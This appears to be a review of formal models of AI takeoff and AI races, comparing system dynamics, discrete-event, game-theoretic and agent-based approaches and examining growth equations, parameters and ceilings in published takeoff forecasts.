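# System dynamics, agent-based, discrete-event and game-theoretic models of AI takeoff and AI races

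## Four kinds of model and the questions put to them

Analysts use formal models of AI takeoff and AI races, which are sets of equations, payoffs or simulation rules, to work out how fast AI might improve and how competing developers might behave while it does. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond it. An AI race is a competition between firms or states to build advanced AI first, in which moving faster can reduce safety. Most of the models are one of four kinds: system dynamics, discrete-event simulation, game theory and agent-based modeling. Each kind has its own building blocks and way of computing results. Analysts borrowed all four from other fields, mainly industrial management, economics and the study of populations.

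Analysts use these models to study much the same questions. How fast will progress be once AI does AI research? When will a given milestone come, and what will delay it? Will rivals cut safety work to get ahead? Will an early lead last? What happens when many different actors interact?

The speed of takeoff depends on recursive self-improvement, the loop behind what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development and so speed up their own successors. AI that merely helps with code or experiments doesn't qualify. Even people who accept the loop disagree about the shape of the growth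 curve as well as its steepness. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that mapped these disputes as a network of linked probabilities, sets out three public positions. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both expect growth with ever shorter doubling times, but only Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump around human level and a result in very few hands. The economist Robin Hanson expects no explosion, only an economy that settles into doubling every few weeks or months.

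Questions about milestones need a measure of AI capability. This is often the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that would take that person eight hours, however long the AI system runs.

### Two developers, four models

Suppose two companies develop advanced AI. Each has a software level, A, the amount of useful AI work it gets from a fixed amount of computing power. The leader's level is twice the follower's. Both levels double every six months, so the follower is now where the leader was six months ago. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint between two countries, also starts with a follower six months behind, and some of the leader's progress diffuses to it. The paper calls the six-month gap "calendar lag".

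A system dynamics model represents the two companies as stocks, flows and feedback loops. *SDGym* (Klu, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) defines stocks as accumulations, flows as the rates at which stocks change, and feedback loops as circular chains of cause that either reinforce a change or counteract it. Here the stocks would be each company's software level, chips and research staff. Better software does more research, which improves the software further, so this loop is reinforcing. If new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, that creates a counteracting loop. The computer then solves the equations and produces a curve for each company and for the gap between them. The model leaves out single training runs and the reasons why either company set its budget where it did. It also leaves out individuals. *From System Dynamics and Discrete Event to Practical Agent Based Modeling*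 (Borshchev and Filippov, 2004) notes that the items in a stock are indistinguishable, so a thousand researchers enter the model as the number 1,000.

In a discrete-event model of the same two companies, the modeler lists events (a training run starts, a safety review ends, a product ships) and the simulation clock jumps from one to the next. This kind of model is especially suited to studying delays caused by waiting. Suppose a single outside evaluator must test every new AI system, and each test takes 30 days. The leader submits a system on day 0 and the follower on day 10. The evaluator is busy until day 30, so the follower's test ends on day 60. The lag has grown from 10 days to 30, although neither company's research has changed speed. If the durations are drawn at random, the model gives a range of dates instead of one. It normally doesn't explain why training runs get shorter, since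 the modeler supplies the durations. The systems in the queue are also passive, so a long wait doesn't prompt anyone to hire a second evaluator.

In a game-theoretic model, each actor picks its best reply to what the others do, given stated payoffs. The modeler specifies the players, the actions open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of actions. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. In the notation of Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, slightly shortened, a profile of strategies s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i,

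g_i(s*_i, s*_others) ≥ g_i(s_i, s*_others),

where g_i is player i's payoff. For the two companies the actions might be to finish safety testing or to skip it, and the payoffs would combine the prize for arriving first with the harm from an accident. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best reply leaves both worse off, is the best-known game of this sort.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model of rival AI firms that share a hazard of disaster. Each firm's internal capabilities become visible, earn money and create risk only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so the firm gains more by breaking an agreement to go slowly. A stock-and-flow model with fixed decision rules could include the same lag but would not produce this result, because its firms don't weigh whether to cheat. However, an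 equilibrium does not show how the players reached it or how long that took. Some games also have several equilibria, and the modeler then needs a further argument for picking one.

An agent-based model simulates many separate actors, each following its own rule. The modeler observes their joint result instead of solving for it. Two companies hardly justify such a model, but even their behavior can be surprising. For example, both might follow the rule of testing their next system unless the rival skipped testing last time. If the follower then skips one test by accident, the leader skips in the next round while the follower tests, the follower skips in the round after that, and they alternate indefinitely. Half of all later systems go untested, although neither company's rule specifies this pattern.

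Agent-based modeling is most useful when the modeler adds chip makers, start-ups, regulators and customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in how a network connects its members can dramatically alter the behavior of the whole group, though it is about interacting AI systems, not firms. But agent-based models are hard to analyze. *A mathematical formalism for agent-based modeling* (2008) lists the shortage of mathematical tools for doing so as a serious drawback, and modelers therefore have to run the models many times and observe the results. The models also don't explain why the actors follow the rules they do.

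### Four structural choices

The four kinds of model differ in a few structural assumptions, meaning assumptions built into a model's form that changing its input numbers cannot undo. The table gives the typical assumptions of each kind, but every cell has exceptions.

| Kind of model | Unit | Time | How actors behave | What the modeler supplies from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Totals | Continuous | Fixed rules, averaged over everyone | Starting levels, strength of each loop |
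| Discrete-event | Individual items | Jumps between events | Passive, along a set route | Arrival times, durations, capacities |
| Game-theoretic | Usually a few players | One move, or a set order of moves | Best replies | Payoffs, available actions, who knows what |
| Agent-based | Many individuals | Events or small equal steps | Each by its own rule | The rules, and who meets whom |

**Totals or individuals.** In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007) measured how much results change when a model tracks totals instead of individuals. They modeled a contagious disease among 200 people twice with the same parameters, once with four differential equations and once person by person. They ran the person-by-person version 1,000 times in each of ten conditions, which combined five kinds of contact network with either identical or varied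 people. In the network where a few people have very many contacts, infections among varied people peaked after 44 days on average, at 23.9% of the population, compared with 48 days and 27.1% in the equations. That difference hardly matters, because chance alone put the peak anywhere from day 4 to day 75 in 95% of the runs.

The final toll did differ. The equations had 98% of people eventually catching the disease, while 95% of the individual runs ended somewhere between 1% and 92%. In 6.8% of the runs the outbreak died out early, which cannot happen in the equations, where a disease that each case passes on to more than one person always takes off. Rahmandad and Sterman expect similar results for the spread of innovations. AI companies are less like epidemics than innovations are, but broadly similar results seem likely for them too. Using averages probably causes little error in estimating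 the overall pace of progress, but a lot in estimating whether one lab in fifty breaks away from the rest.

Lorenz and Jost note in *Towards an orientation framework in multi-paradigm modeling* that the technical difference between continuous-time and event-based models is smaller than it looks, since a computer solves even a continuous model in short steps. They care more about what a modeler smooths away, and they advise against smoothing out jumps when the jumps are the problem. In a variant of the two-developer case, for example, the follower trails by five months, and each company's level changes only when it releases a system, which it does every six months, doubling its level each time. The follower is then tied with the leader for one month in every six. Smooth curves with the same doubling time and lag put the leader about 78% ahead throughout. A government that wanted to know whether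 the leader is always ahead would get opposite answers from the two models, even though both are based on the same release dates.

**Best replies or fixed rules.** Suppose a regulator requires outside testing for every AI system above a certain size. In a model with fixed rules, companies keep building at the sizes they had planned, and the number of tests goes up. In a model with best replies, each company weighs the cost of a test against the value of the extra size, and some stop just short of the threshold. Neither treatment is right in general, because a start-up in its first month calculates less than a best-reply model assumes, and a large company with a policy department calculates more than a fixed-rule model allows.

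**Endogenous and exogenous quantities.** Modelers call a quantity endogenous when the model itself generates it and exogenous when they feed it in. Safety spending in the two-developer case could be a constant 10% of the budget, which is exogenous, or an amount that shrinks as the follower closes in, which is endogenous. Only the endogenous version can generate a spiral in which a narrowing gap cuts safety work and the faster pace narrows the gap again. Borshchev (2013), in *Multi-Method Modeling*, observes that people who stick to a single paradigm tend to either use cumbersome workarounds or leave part of the problem outside the model. Rahmandad and Sterman contrast a population model that follows every person but takes birth and death rates as given with one that treats the population as a whole but makes those rates depend on food, health care and pollution. A modeler could in principle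 have both the detail and the breadth, but budgets and computing time force a choice in practice.

When to end a simulation is also a choice of this type. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the takeoff period ends when the first of the two countries reaches the final milestone. The paper describes this rule as an assumption, not a result. Anyone who thinks the months after that are the dangerous ones will want a different stopping rule.

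### A wrong number and a wrong structure

A wrong input is easier to fix. Suppose an analyst sets the leading company's doubling time at six months when it is really four. Over two years, the model gives four doublings, a 16-fold gain, while the company makes six, a 64-fold gain. The analyst can correct the doubling time without changing the rest of the model.

Monte Carlo simulation handles this kind of uncertainty by running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. If the doubling time can lie anywhere between four and eight months, the gain over two years ranges from 8-fold to 64-fold. Petropoulos and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty about outputs "input uncertainty". But the doubling time stays constant within each run, so none of the runs will show progress stalling after a year. A reader who assumes the spread covers everything the analyst is unsure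 of will be too confident.

A wrong structure is harder to notice because it can fit the record perfectly. Suppose the lead between the two companies is measured in doublings, so that a twofold lead is one doubling, and the leader's research adds two doublings a year. The follower's own research adds only one, but the follower also copies the leader, which adds one doubling a year for each doubling of the lead. When the lead is one doubling, the follower therefore also gains two a year, and the lead stays constant. An analyst who leaves copying out of the model sees both companies doubling twice a year and enters two for the follower's own research. The model then reproduces the past exactly.

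If the leader then tightens its security and the copying stops, the analyst's model predicts no change in the lead. In fact, the follower drops to one doubling a year, and after three years the lead has grown from twofold to sixteenfold. If the leader pauses instead, the analyst expects the follower to catch up in six months. It actually takes ln 2 years, a little over eight months, because the copying falls to zero as the distance D closes: D changes at the rate −(1 + D) per year, which gives D = 2e^(−t) − 1. *Agreements Have a Clock* rightly distinguishes calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead. No single figure for the follower's research speed fixes the analyst's model. Two doublings a year fits the past but gives the wrong result for both interventions. One a year gives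 the right result for tighter security, but it doesn't fit the past and puts the catch-up time at twelve months.

The disease study showed the same problem in controlled conditions. Rahmandad and Sterman treated their person-by-person simulations as the real world and fitted the equations to them 2,000 times. The median fit to cumulative cases explained more than 98.5% of the variation in every condition, including those where the equations' assumptions about who meets whom were plainly false. In the clustered and varied populations, the fitted parameters were biased because they had shifted to make up for the missing structure. Rahmandad and Sterman warn that such a model may respond to a policy quite differently from the population it was fitted to. This is a problem for AI forecasting, where a close match with past trends is often a modeler's main evidence.

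Lorenz and Jost illustrate the underlying logic with a broken glass. Someone who knows that dropped glasses break, and finds a broken one, may conclude that it fell. That conclusion may be false even though the rule is true, because glasses break in other ways. A modeler who attributes every steady lead to equal research speeds reasons in the same way, and working within a paradigm makes the habit worse because the modeler then has one favorite cause for everything.

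However, disagreements that seem to result from model structure can result from the input numbers instead. Rahmandad and Sterman describe an example involving smallpox. Kaplan, Craft and Wein had used equations for a city of 10 million and concluded that, after an attack, vaccinating everybody would save many more people than tracing and vaccinating contacts. Halloran and colleagues simulated 2,000 individuals, favored tracing, and blamed the disagreement on the equations' assumption that everyone mixes with everyone. Kaplan and Wein then ran their equations with the Halloran group's numbers and came close to reproducing its results. Swapping inputs between two rival models is an easy test and is sensible to try before arguing about paradigms.

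### Where the kinds shade into one another

The boundaries between the four kinds of model are conventions. An equation in which the rate of change of A depends on A has one stock, one flow and one loop, so this report counts it as a very small system dynamics model, though the economists and forecasters who write such equations seldom use the name. The same goes for larger models such as Tom Davidson's, which Sarma and colleagues class as "compute-centric". Davidson explicitly models the loop from AI to AI research, with inputs for how readily AI replaces human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient, and obtains a distribution of takeoff speeds.

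The categories also overlap formally. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) cites a theorem by the simulation researcher Charles Macal that every well-formed system dynamics model has an equivalent agent-based model. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) classes agent-based simulations as discrete-event simulations in which the agents' actions trigger most of the changes. Rahmandad and Sterman would treat the approaches as regions in one space of assumptions instead of rival paradigms, with intermediate cases such as equations that count whole individuals and determine at random who moves. Their view is probably the most accurate. The four names are still useful because people trained in one approach tend to make the same set of assumptions, often without noticing that they had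 a choice.

Evolutionary game theory falls between game-theoretic and agent-based models. It keeps the payoffs of game theory, but actors don't work out a best reply. Instead, strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, through imitation or because the actors who use them survive. Petropoulos and colleagues classify it as one of the branches of game theory for very large numbers of players, where the behavior of the group matters more than any individual decision. With the same payoffs, a modeler can write equations for the share of companies that skip safety tests, which gives something close to a stock-and-flow model, or simulate each company copying a more successful neighbor, which gives an agent-based model.

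## Stock-and-flow models of AI that improves AI

Most estimates of takeoff speed start from a system dynamics model with a single equation, which describes the growth of the software level A. The equation comes from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for how fast a society produces new ideas. Takeoff modelers have since applied the law to AI research, with AI systems in place of human researchers.

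### From Jones's law to the growth equation

In the notation of Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Jones's law is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here dA/dt is the rate of change of A, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, is a penalty for crowding, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate the rest. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent β, which is above zero, is a penalty for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With β = 0.4 and a fixed workforce, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24%, so a fixed workforce can't sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, real economies sustained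 exponential growth because their populations kept growing.

Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows with the software. Labor then equals the computing power devoted to research, C, times the useful work that each unit of computing power yields, which is A. Substituting L = C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant. Call it k, write g for 1 + λ − β, and the result is the growth equation:

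dA/dt = k × A^g.

The software level now affects its own growth in two ways. A higher level means more research labor, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also means that the easy improvements have already been made, which subtracts β. Growth is exponential if λ equals β and faster than any exponential if λ is larger.

There is a second way to put this condition, which is easier to compare with data. Suppose the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate n and software improves at a steady rate s. The growth rate δ × L^λ × A^(−β) can stay constant only if L^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β, so λn = βs and s/n = λ/β. Cumulative research effort also grows at the rate n in the long run, which means that software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort. That ratio is r, the returns to software research. It is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, and so exactly when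 g is above 1. (Forethought's paper uses the letter r for the exponent g, which invites confusion.)

For any g other than 1, the solution with A starting at 1 is A = [1 − (g − 1)kt]^(−1/(g−1)). For g = 1 it is e^(kt). With k = 1 per year, the software level develops like this:

| Year | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
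| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After a year, a measurement of A accurate only to within 15% couldn't distinguish the middle curve from either of the others. By year 4 the highest curve is 165 times the lowest, and at year 5 it reaches infinity, which is what singular growth means. The difference matters just as much for exponents closer to 1. An exponent of 0.95 gives 38 at year 4 and never produces a singularity, while 1.05 gives 87 and a singularity at year 20.

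Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and Forethought is unsure whether anybody in the field does. In its view, something that the equation leaves out must start to limit growth before the singular date. The practical question is how much A grows before that happens.

### Automating research task by task

The growth equation applies only after AI has taken over all the research. Two larger models also cover the years in which it does part of the work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would separate AI able to take over 20% of cognitive work from AI able to take over all of it, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. The central quantity is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the software level. For the largest training run,

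effective compute = software level × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective training compute as 20% automation, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

In a toy calculation without any AI automation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. The more careful treatment of human investment in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model lengthens this to about twelve years. Letting AI speed up research as it automates more tasks then shortens it to about five years, even though AI does only part of the research for most of that time.

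The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* places three production functions at the model's core, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labor and effective compute, and their output determines how much capital and compute the next time step starts with. The functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), so one parameter sets how easily an abundant input can replace a scarce one. When replacement is hard, the scarce input limits output. In Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*, for example, unlimited cognitive labor would raise world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed as they are.

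In a Monte Carlo simulation over all the inputs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5. The size of the gap matters most but has the weakest evidence, because Davidson had only loose analogies from machine learning and biology to estimate it. The *Takeoff speeds report* also acknowledges that most of the quantities it uses to describe takeoff are not straightforwardly measurable. For example, "the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate" is clearly defined, but nobody publishes data on it over time.

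Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) embeds a similar loop in a model of the world economy. GATE's stock of effective compute rises as software improves and companies buy chips, and falls as chips fail at a rate of 30% a year. Better software raises the value of every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. Rapid expansion costs disproportionately more because chip factories take around two years to build.

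In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10% until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, up to 100%. At the default settings, full automation needs 10^36.5 operations and the rise starts about six orders of magnitude below that, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of all tasks. More automation raises output, and some of the output pays for more chips and research. GATE simulates paths for output, investment and automation.

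GATE's law for software is Jones's law with money in place of labor:

(dA/dt)/A = θ × A^(−φ) × I^λ,

where I is research spending, θ is a constant and φ does the job of β. The defaults are λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32. If spending rose in proportion to A, the growth exponent would be 1 + 0.14 − 0.32 = 0.82, well short of singular growth. But Epoch AI obtained 0.14 by starting with 0.4, an estimate for human labor that comes mainly from the chess program Stockfish, and multiplying it by 0.35 because extra money buys less than proportionate extra labor. AI labor grows one for one with A at fixed computing power, so that discount doesn't apply to it. With 0.4 the exponent is 1.08. The choice between money and AI labor as the research input, which looks like bookkeeping, puts GATE's software law on one side of the threshold or the other.

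Epoch AI defends using money as a simplification that suits both human and automated research, if users adjust λ. Some other inputs, such as the price and speed of current chips, are measured. The estimate of the compute needed for full automation comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and ranges from 10^33 to 10^41 operations.

### After full automation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin at the point where AI replaces every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power fixed from then on. Research in their model needs experiments as well as thought, so research input is L^α × C^(1−α), where α is the weight of thinking. Only L grows, and the exponent shrinks to

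g = 1 + λα − β,

while r becomes λα/β. Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give g = 1.05 and r = 1.2. At first, then, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the previous one.

The simulation draws four inputs at random. The initial speed-up of software progress from full automation ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. The third input is how much further software can improve before it hits a ceiling, which ranges from 6 to 16 years' worth of recent AI progress. The fourth, λα, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 and affects how quickly progress accelerates or slows, but not which of the two happens.

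Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI will make more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it will make more than ten years' worth. A year of progress here means what AI recently gained in a year from software and computing power combined. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

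The feedback loop contributes little to these two figures. In the model, software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it recently has. The initial speed-up has a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling between 2 and 32 is equally likely, and it exceeds 6 in 60% of draws. It exceeds 20, the factor needed for ten years of progress, in 17%. The full simulation, which includes the loop, gives 57% and 18% before rounding. A model in which full automation gave a one-off boost and progress then continued at a constant rate would therefore produce nearly the same figures. The loop matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, against 21% from the initial boost alone.

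The speed-up is therefore the first assumption to check for anyone who doubts the 60%. The evidence for it includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. It also includes the model's own formula, in which thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3 and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easier improvements.

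The evidence on r is better but still thin. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. It finds that software has probably grown faster, so r is probably above 1. But software progress is hard to measure. For language models, the paper cites an Epoch estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given quality halves every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a halving time of 8 months implied an r of 1.4, the uncertainty in the halving time alone would give a range for r of about 0.8 to 2.2.

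Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, Epoch's estimate for computer vision, and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
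| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but most change the estimate by more than the gap between the final figure and 1. Omitting only the second, for improvements after the main training run, and keeping the rest in proportion would give about 0.8. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 fairly reflects this sensitivity. At the median λα, it corresponds to growth exponents from 0.55 to 1.22, or from rapid stagnation to an explosion.

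### Coding, research taste and a simpler alternative

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from the present to superintelligence and splits research into two skills. Coding determines how fast a company can implement experiments, and research taste is the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from them. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, and finally improves itself without human help.

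Coding labor and computing power together determine how many experiments the company runs. Multiplying that number by taste gives research effort, and software follows Jones's law, with research effort in place of L^λ. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, whereas better taste avoids this bottleneck by making each experiment worth more. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of AI's capabilities quicker than the last.

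The condition for it follows from the growth equation. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles, and everything except software and taste stays fixed. Research effort then grows as A^m, and

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+m−β).

This is the growth equation with m in place of λ, so a taste-only singularity requires m to be larger than β. The AI Futures Project finds that this holds in 38% of its simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so m/β is about 0.79. Davidson and Houlden call the corresponding ratio r, and their median is 1.2. These are two of the most detailed estimates of the ratio, and their medians are on opposite sides of 1, though each estimate's range includes the other's median.

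With the inputs the forecaster Eli Lifland prefers, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly to account for things the model omits, such as AI that designs and builds better hardware. The estimate of how much effective compute automated coding requires comes from extrapolating time horizons, and the estimate of how fast taste improves comes from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the inputs have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

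This model has 33 parameters, while the one in Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight. Kwa wrote it in February 2026 for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and criticizes the larger model for its sensitivity to time horizons. A single parameter in the larger model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

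The simpler model assumes that AI does a fraction f of research tasks so quickly that they never cause delay, while humans concentrate on the rest. Human labor per remaining task is then L/(1 − f), and

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β).

The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and never quite reaches 1. At 99% automation, humans put 100 times as much labor into each remaining task. But α is roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.6 to 5. Growth in computing power, which the modeler sets as an input, contributes more.

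The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa calls the input ranges "basically educated guesses" and thinks testing the model on past data is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Controlled trials of how much AI speeds up developers, repeated over time, could provide better measurements.

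METR says that the S-curve and the absence of research taste make faster-than-exponential growth impossible unless the inputs themselves grow that fast. This result also depends on METR's parameter ranges. As f approaches 1, labor per remaining task grows in proportion to A^v, where v is the steepness of the S-curve, and the growth exponent approaches 1 + αv − β. In METR's ranges αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the exponent never exceeds 0.93. With the same equations, a steep enough S-curve would push it above 1. Even with an exponent below 1, progress can be extremely fast as long as computing power keeps growing, and most of the simulations show software efficiency rising at least a thousandfold by 2035.

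### One pool of research effort

The growth equation treats all research effort as a single quantity, so two copies of an AI system can be worth the same as one suitably improved copy. Davidson and Houlden therefore have to convert every gain in capability into an equivalent number of copies, which is how r doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. The AI Futures Project considers parallel copies a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. Forethought's 2026 paper argues that equations of this kind describe an explosion of labor rather than intelligence. It regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter whenever that was more effective.

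Pooling can also hide bottlenecks. Davidson and Houlden multiply powers of labor and computing power (a form known as Cobb-Douglas), so enough labor can make up for any shortage of experiments. The AI Futures Model uses a CES function in which the two are slight complements, with a substitution parameter of about −0.15, where zero would be Cobb-Douglas. This small difference matters more as labor grows. If the two inputs have equal weight and computing power is fixed, multiplying labor by 100 raises research output 10-fold under Cobb-Douglas and about 7-fold under the CES function. Multiplying labor by a million raises output 1,000-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 46-fold under the CES function, which can never raise output more than about 100-fold, however much labor AI supplies.

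METR uses a Cobb-Douglas production function and points out that the ratio of labor to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period it models, a range in which the choice of production function matters little. That is a good reason to use Cobb-Douglas in a forecast that ends at 99% automation, but not in a model of what follows, when the number of AI researchers could multiply many thousands of times.

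Forethought's 2025 paper gives a different reply to the bottleneck, pointing out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. To test the related worry that training each new system takes time, Davidson and Houlden assumed that developers use part of every software gain to shorten training. The one-year probabilities changed by only a percentage point or two.

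### Research that can be split up without limit

The exponent λ already accounts for crowding, but each doubling of researchers still speeds up research by the same factor, however many there already are. With λ = 0.6, 100,000 times as many researchers would make research 1,000 times as fast, so a year's progress at the original speed would take less than nine hours.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has the same problem, since some of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to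 avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second stock, "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing and recombining research. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits progress. If the technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion can be slower, or automation can raise the growth rate once without further acceleration.

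Suppose, as a simplification, that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^q. When that limit binds, the exponent in Davidson and Houlden's model becomes 1 + λαq − β, which is above 1 only if q exceeds 1/r. At their median r of 1.2, q must exceed 0.83. Parallelization technology would then need to improve nearly as fast as software, and nobody has measured whether it does.

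Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every experiment log. But he sees this as a large one-time gain, not a reason to think the limit disappears. His objection mostly doesn't apply to research taste, because better judgment speeds up research without adding researchers. It therefore weakens Davidson and Houlden's model more than the taste-driven part of the AI Futures Model.

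An experiment could help settle the matter. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

### A power law far outside its data

A constant g means that the relation between A and its growth stays the same at every level of A. The largest historical gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found was about 100-fold (2 orders of magnitude) over three years, but their simulations allow for gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

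Other equations could fit the same history. Forethought's 2026 paper shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without being singular. With dA/dt = A × ln A, the software level grows as a double exponential and stays finite at every date. The paper also argues that singular growth requires the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes, to shrink toward zero. Growth without a singularity isn't necessarily slower. Starting from A = 2, the double exponential reaches about 3 × 10^16 at year 4, while the equation with g = 1.2 has reached only about 600,000, a few months before its singularity. Whether an equation has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much progress the next few years would bring.

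Modelers mostly respond by adding a ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the distance, counted in doublings, and from then on progress slows. GATE multiplies the growth rate of software by

(ln A_max − ln A)/(ln A_max − ln A_0),

where A_0 is the starting level and A_max the highest level possible. If software can improve 10,000-fold in total, this factor has halved the growth rate by the time it has improved 100-fold.

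The ceilings prevent infinities, but their values are also extrapolations. Epoch AI calls its maximum highly speculative and allows anything from 50 times to 100 million times the current level. The default is 10,000 in its parameter table and 100,000 in the accompanying explanation. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning and then estimate how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner, which they admit involves a fair amount of guesswork. They also concede that returns could worsen long before the ceiling or hold up until just short of it. A cap makes a model more believable about where growth ends, but adds little information about how fast the next tenfold improvement will come.

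### No rivals

All five models describe one developer or one economy with a common stock of software, which amounts to assuming that competitors share all their discoveries. If two companies instead each had half the computing power and shared nothing, each company's k would be about a third lower, because the constant k is proportional to C^λ (here λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which give g = 1.2). Secrecy would therefore move the singular date in the earlier example from year 5 to year 7.6, although total computing power is the same.

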